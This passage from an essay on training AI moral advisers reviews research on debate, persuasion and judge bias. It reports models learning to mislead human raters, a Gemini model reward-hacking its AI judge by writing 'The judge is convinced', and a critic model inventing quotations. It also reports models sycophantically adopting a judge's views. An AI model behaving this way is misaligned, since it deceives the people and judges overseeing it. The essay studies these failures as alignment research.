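Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer a more specific explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it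 rests on only five pairings. In a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they report that the judge must also be above a minimum level of ability, much as Irving and Askell suspected.

### The effect of a persuasive style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether judges can be led astray by the way a debater argues. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, two AI debaters accused different suspects, only one of whom was guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in a style designed to exploit a known bias:

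- **anchoring**, which relies on people's attachment to the first information they receive
- **verbosity**, or greater length
- **fallacies**, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations
- **jargon** that sounds professional but adds nothing

The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent person in others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

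The styles shifted judgements towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. A debater who would otherwise win half the time would therefore win nearly 59 per cent. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment can't show which styles work.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how much a randomly chosen piece of jargon would matter. It may be more informative about training, which also selects for whatever persuades the judge.

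Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason. That reason may have persuaded some judges, which would be sensible.

The honest side had surprisingly little advantage. Judges identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, an average of about 52 per cent. The cases were hard by design, because the innocent suspect in each was the one earlier readers had suspected most. The gap between 63 and 41 per cent may not reflect an advantage to speaking first, because each story had a fixed speaking order. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier to solve.

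### Debates about moral questions

Both studies used questions to which the experimenters knew the right answers. Carro and colleagues chose such questions because a change of mind about a moral question does not show that anyone's judgement has improved. They plan a separate study that would measure bias and fairness, instead of accuracy, on subjective questions.

Some of the same researchers had already tested debate on moral questions, using models as judges. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), they collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models for their views on each one several times, varying the wording. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. In some debates, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The researchers wrote each description so that the judge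 would probably disagree with the model. One description was of a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

When the models had a description of the judge, they often abandoned their own view for the side the judge would like, but they seldom did so without one. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If a model advising the nurse learned that she had already decided to lie, it might well give the mercy argument for that reason alone.

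The models won more debates when they argued for their own view. The 2025 paper takes this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often agreed with them. It chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time regardless of who was debating, which suggests that its own opinion strongly influenced its verdicts.

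GPT-5 then compared individual arguments by the same model without being told which side matched the model's own view. It tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant, even though they lost more debates. Training on wins would therefore reward different arguments than training on quality ratings. Neither measure came from people, so the result doesn't show which is closer to good moral reasoning.

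The format of a discussion can also affect a moral verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models discuss 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6 per cent of the debates and Gemini in 41 per cent. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became highly likely to go along with the previous speaker. The dilemmas were the same and only the order of speaking had changed, so the arguments can't fully explain the difference.

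### What happens when a model picks the most accepted argument

A simple calculation shows what a developer gets by rewarding acceptance. Suppose that how readily people accept an argument is the sum of two things:

acceptance = merit + rhetoric

Merit is how well an argument supports its conclusion. Rhetoric is everything else that makes people accept it, such as length, confidence and flattery. Suppose the two are unrelated and normally distributed, and that rhetoric varies twice as much as merit, with a standard deviation of 2 rather than 1. The 2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for moral arguments.

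A model writes 16 arguments about the nurse, and the developer keeps the one that people accept most. The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of acceptance is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, so the winning argument scores 1.77 × 2.24 = 3.95 above average. Merit accounts for one fifth of the variance in acceptance, so it supplies one fifth of this score, and rhetoric supplies the rest:

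- merit rises by 3.95 × 1/5 = 0.79
- rhetoric rises by 3.95 × 4/5 = 3.16

If the developer could see merit directly, the best of the 16 arguments would be 1.77 better than average. Choosing by acceptance achieves less than half of that improvement and adds a lot of rhetoric. Choosing the best of 100 by acceptance would raise merit by 1.12 and rhetoric by 4.49, so in this model more selection always produces better arguments, but inefficiently.

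That comforting result depends on merit and rhetoric being unrelated. In a reply of limited length, a sentence that flatters the nurse takes the place of one that gives her a reason. If r is the correlation between merit and rhetoric, the average change in merit is:

change in merit = 1.77 × (1 + 2r) / √(5 + 4r)

When r is below −0.5, choosing the most accepted argument lowers merit. At −0.6, for example, choosing the most accepted of 16 arguments lowers merit by 0.22 and raises rhetoric by 3.07. People would like the chosen argument more than the average one even though it would be worse.

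Both outcomes occur in practice. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 answers to each of a set of difficult problems and used a weaker model to score them. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a developer drew n answers from the pool and kept the one with the highest score. If an answer ranks kth from the bottom in a pool of N, the probability of keeping it is:

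P(keep) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and ten draws, the top-scoring answer has an 18 per cent chance of being kept, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. On visual logic puzzles, this kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. On ten programming problems, the judge became more likely to approve the chosen answers, but fewer of them were correct.

### Training for acceptance

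Training applies much more pressure than picking from a list, because a model can learn tricks it would almost never produce by chance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of training on ordinary human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on ratings of their answers to reading and programming questions, then asked people with limited time to judge whether new answers were right. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming ones.

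In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with 19 models affected the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those claims less accurate. This makes it hard to tell merit from rhetoric at a glance, because a reply full of factual claims looks like one with a lot of merit.

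AI judges are vulnerable too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, judged by a weaker Gemini model that did not see the correct answers. The solutions improved at first, but then their accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to write as if it were the judge, adding comments such as "The judge is convinced". Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions did this, and later almost all of them did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

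Kenton and colleagues noticed the fall in accuracy only because they had an answer key. A developer training a model to advise the nurse would see approval rise but would have no measure of accuracy to compare it with. The developer could not tell whether the advice had improved or when to stop training.

### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues then gave the model an opponent. One copy, called Alice, solved the problem, and another, called Bob, criticised the solution before the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest:

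Alice's reward = r, Bob's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Both copies kept learning as they competed.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The opponent raised peak accuracy by only two points, but accuracy then stayed high, whereas it fell when the judge worked alone. For moral advice, this stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when best to stop. Alice's late solutions also lacked the impersonation that had fooled the judge before.

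However, Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when some versions of his instructions told him to confirm them and criticise only real mistakes, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution. In early trials without a word limit, his criticisms grew very long and he won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, and they think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, answers became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

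Earlier results also suggested that having an opponent helps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters who had read a story argued about it in front of judges who had not. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one, which helped judges find the right answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after models trained to win debates. Training a single advocate to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

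In these experiments, a wrong answer had a flaw that an opponent could find. In the story debates, for example, one side could quote a passage that the other could not explain away. But the planning argument and the mercy argument might both be free of mistakes, and the judge would then pick the one they already preferred or the one that sounded better. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

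Even on factual questions, an opponent can't correct every weakness in a judge. If a judge's mistakes are random, they favour each side about equally over thousands of debates. But if a judge always falls for confident language, a model can learn to exploit that. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They call the problem judge hacking and suggest that diverse juries might reduce it.

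### Juries and rebuttals

According to the calculation about merit and rhetoric, a jury would help if its members agree about merit but fall for different kinds of rhetoric. For example, nine judges could rate each argument, and the developer would use their average.

| Judges | Gain in merit from picking the best of 16 |
|---|---|
| One judge | 0.79 |
| Nine judges who all fall for the same rhetoric | 0.79 |
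| Nine judges who share half of the variance in rhetoric | 0.98 |
| Nine judges who fall for unrelated rhetoric | 1.47 |

Adding judges to a panel does little good if they all have the same weakness. Carro and colleagues' experiments with model judges are consistent with this. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve accuracy. Discussing a debate made seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate, but it raised the accuracy of seven judges based on different models from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The diverse judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from the models alone.

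Conformity seems to have harmed the panels of identical judges. In groups of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement made the groups' decisions worse. *SLMJury* also found that, on questions with right and wrong answers, no group of judges did better after discussion than its strongest member did alone. A developer would do better to collect separate votes from varied judges than to make them agree.

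For moral questions, a varied jury has to include people with different moral outlooks. Nurses, relatives and chaplains would probably fall for different appeals, so an argument that impressed all of them would be less likely to have succeeded by flattering one group. It might also be bland, as the Habermas Machine's statements could be.

The evidence on rebuttals is less clear. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob then made training noticeably more stable, even though Bob invented quotations and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. With the ordinary judge, rebuttals had no advantage. Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train the debaters, also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a criticism prevented the fall in accuracy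 on programming problems and a rebuttal raised accuracy further, but on formal proofs the rebuttal lowered it.

One round of criticism is therefore a sensible minimum, and a reply is worth adding if the judge is weak. A fair format would also keep the speaking order from favouring either side. In the 2025 debates on moral questions, the model judge tended to favour whoever spoke second. To reduce this bias, debaters can write at the same time, and a developer can show the judge the two sides in both orders and average the results.

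### Controlling style and helping judges

A developer could address the problem directly by limiting style, either with a word limit or by having a separate model rewrite every argument in the same plain style before anyone rates it. In the calculation, halving the standard deviation of rhetoric from 2 to 1 would raise the gain in merit from 0.79 to 1.25, nearly as much as using a jury of nine judges with unrelated weaknesses would. Kenton and colleagues' word limit kept Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it also stopped him from explaining subtle mistakes properly. When they tried to make Alice write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly.

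Rewriting moral arguments can remove some of the reasons in them. If a daughter describes how her father asked the same question every night, a plain summary might say only that patients sometimes repeat questions. Her story may move people for bad reasons, but it may also show them something about what her father wants. The developer would have to ask the people who wrote the arguments whether the rewritten versions keep their reasons.

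Keeping information about the judge from the debaters would also help. In the 2025 experiment, models mostly kept to their own views when they knew nothing about the judge. Withholding this information is easy during training but not afterwards, because people reveal their opinions when they ask for advice.

Judges might also learn to resist persuasion. After the detective debates, Liu and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed a bias. Those who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among everyone else. Fewer than a third identified it, so there seems to be room for training. But the researchers asked only after people had reached a verdict. People may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected, so noticing the bias may not have protected anyone.

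They also found that participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others who gave explanations. This suggests that giving judges a checklist might help. Again, better detectives may simply pay more attention to evidence, so a checklist might not improve other people's judgements. Liu and colleagues propose asking judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, but note that researchers have yet to test this in AI debates. For the hospice case, a checklist could include whether an argument gets the facts right and whether it answers the other side's best point.

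A developer could also ask people to rate an argument again a week later. The later rating would be closer to the argument's merit if the effect of confident language wore off faster than the effect of a good reason. If both wore off at the same rate, the developer would choose the same arguments as before, but from weaker ratings. None of the debate experiments described here tested this. Many Deliberative Poll participants returned to their old opinions, which shows that a discussion's influence can fade, but not which part of it faded first.

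In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues suggest a related approach in which raters, before scoring a piece of advice, see a simulation of what happens after someone follows it. This would make it harder for a model to earn a high score with a promise that proves false. A rater might learn that the man slept well after the nurse's lie but died before telephoning his brother, and would still have to decide which fact mattered more.

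### The same risk with verdict labels

Verdict labels have this problem too. When a rater says that reply A is better than reply B, the choice depends on both merit and rhetoric, so the same calculation applies. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead from ordinary ratings of answers, with no debate involved. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

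Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, the format of most preference data. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than one that saw a single solution, because the choices depended on things other than correctness. If the result applies to people too, a developer who avoids argument data for fear of rhetoric may be keeping a method that is more vulnerable to it.

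Training on verdicts about cases is safer because raters are not judging a model's reply. A system such as Delphi, which only predicts labels such as "wrong" for the nurse's lie, is not rewarded for flattering anyone. But that safety disappears once a developer uses the predictions to score a chatbot's replies, because the chatbot can then learn to describe a case in whatever way earns a higher score.

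Training on arguments carries an extra danger, because a model that learns from debates gets a lot of practice at persuasion and could use that skill on people who have no opposing debater to warn them. The nurse would normally receive one reply from a single adviser, an arrangement that brought no improvement in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping an opponent in the finished product, so that the nurse sees the strongest objection next to the advice.

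Developers could also use ratings of arguments without rewarding persuasion. A model can learn to predict whether people on both sides think an argument supports its conclusion, and developers can test those predictions on arguments with planted mistakes and padded wording before training a chatbot on them. Ordinary comparisons between whole replies seldom allow this check, because the replies usually differ in advice, reasons and style at once.
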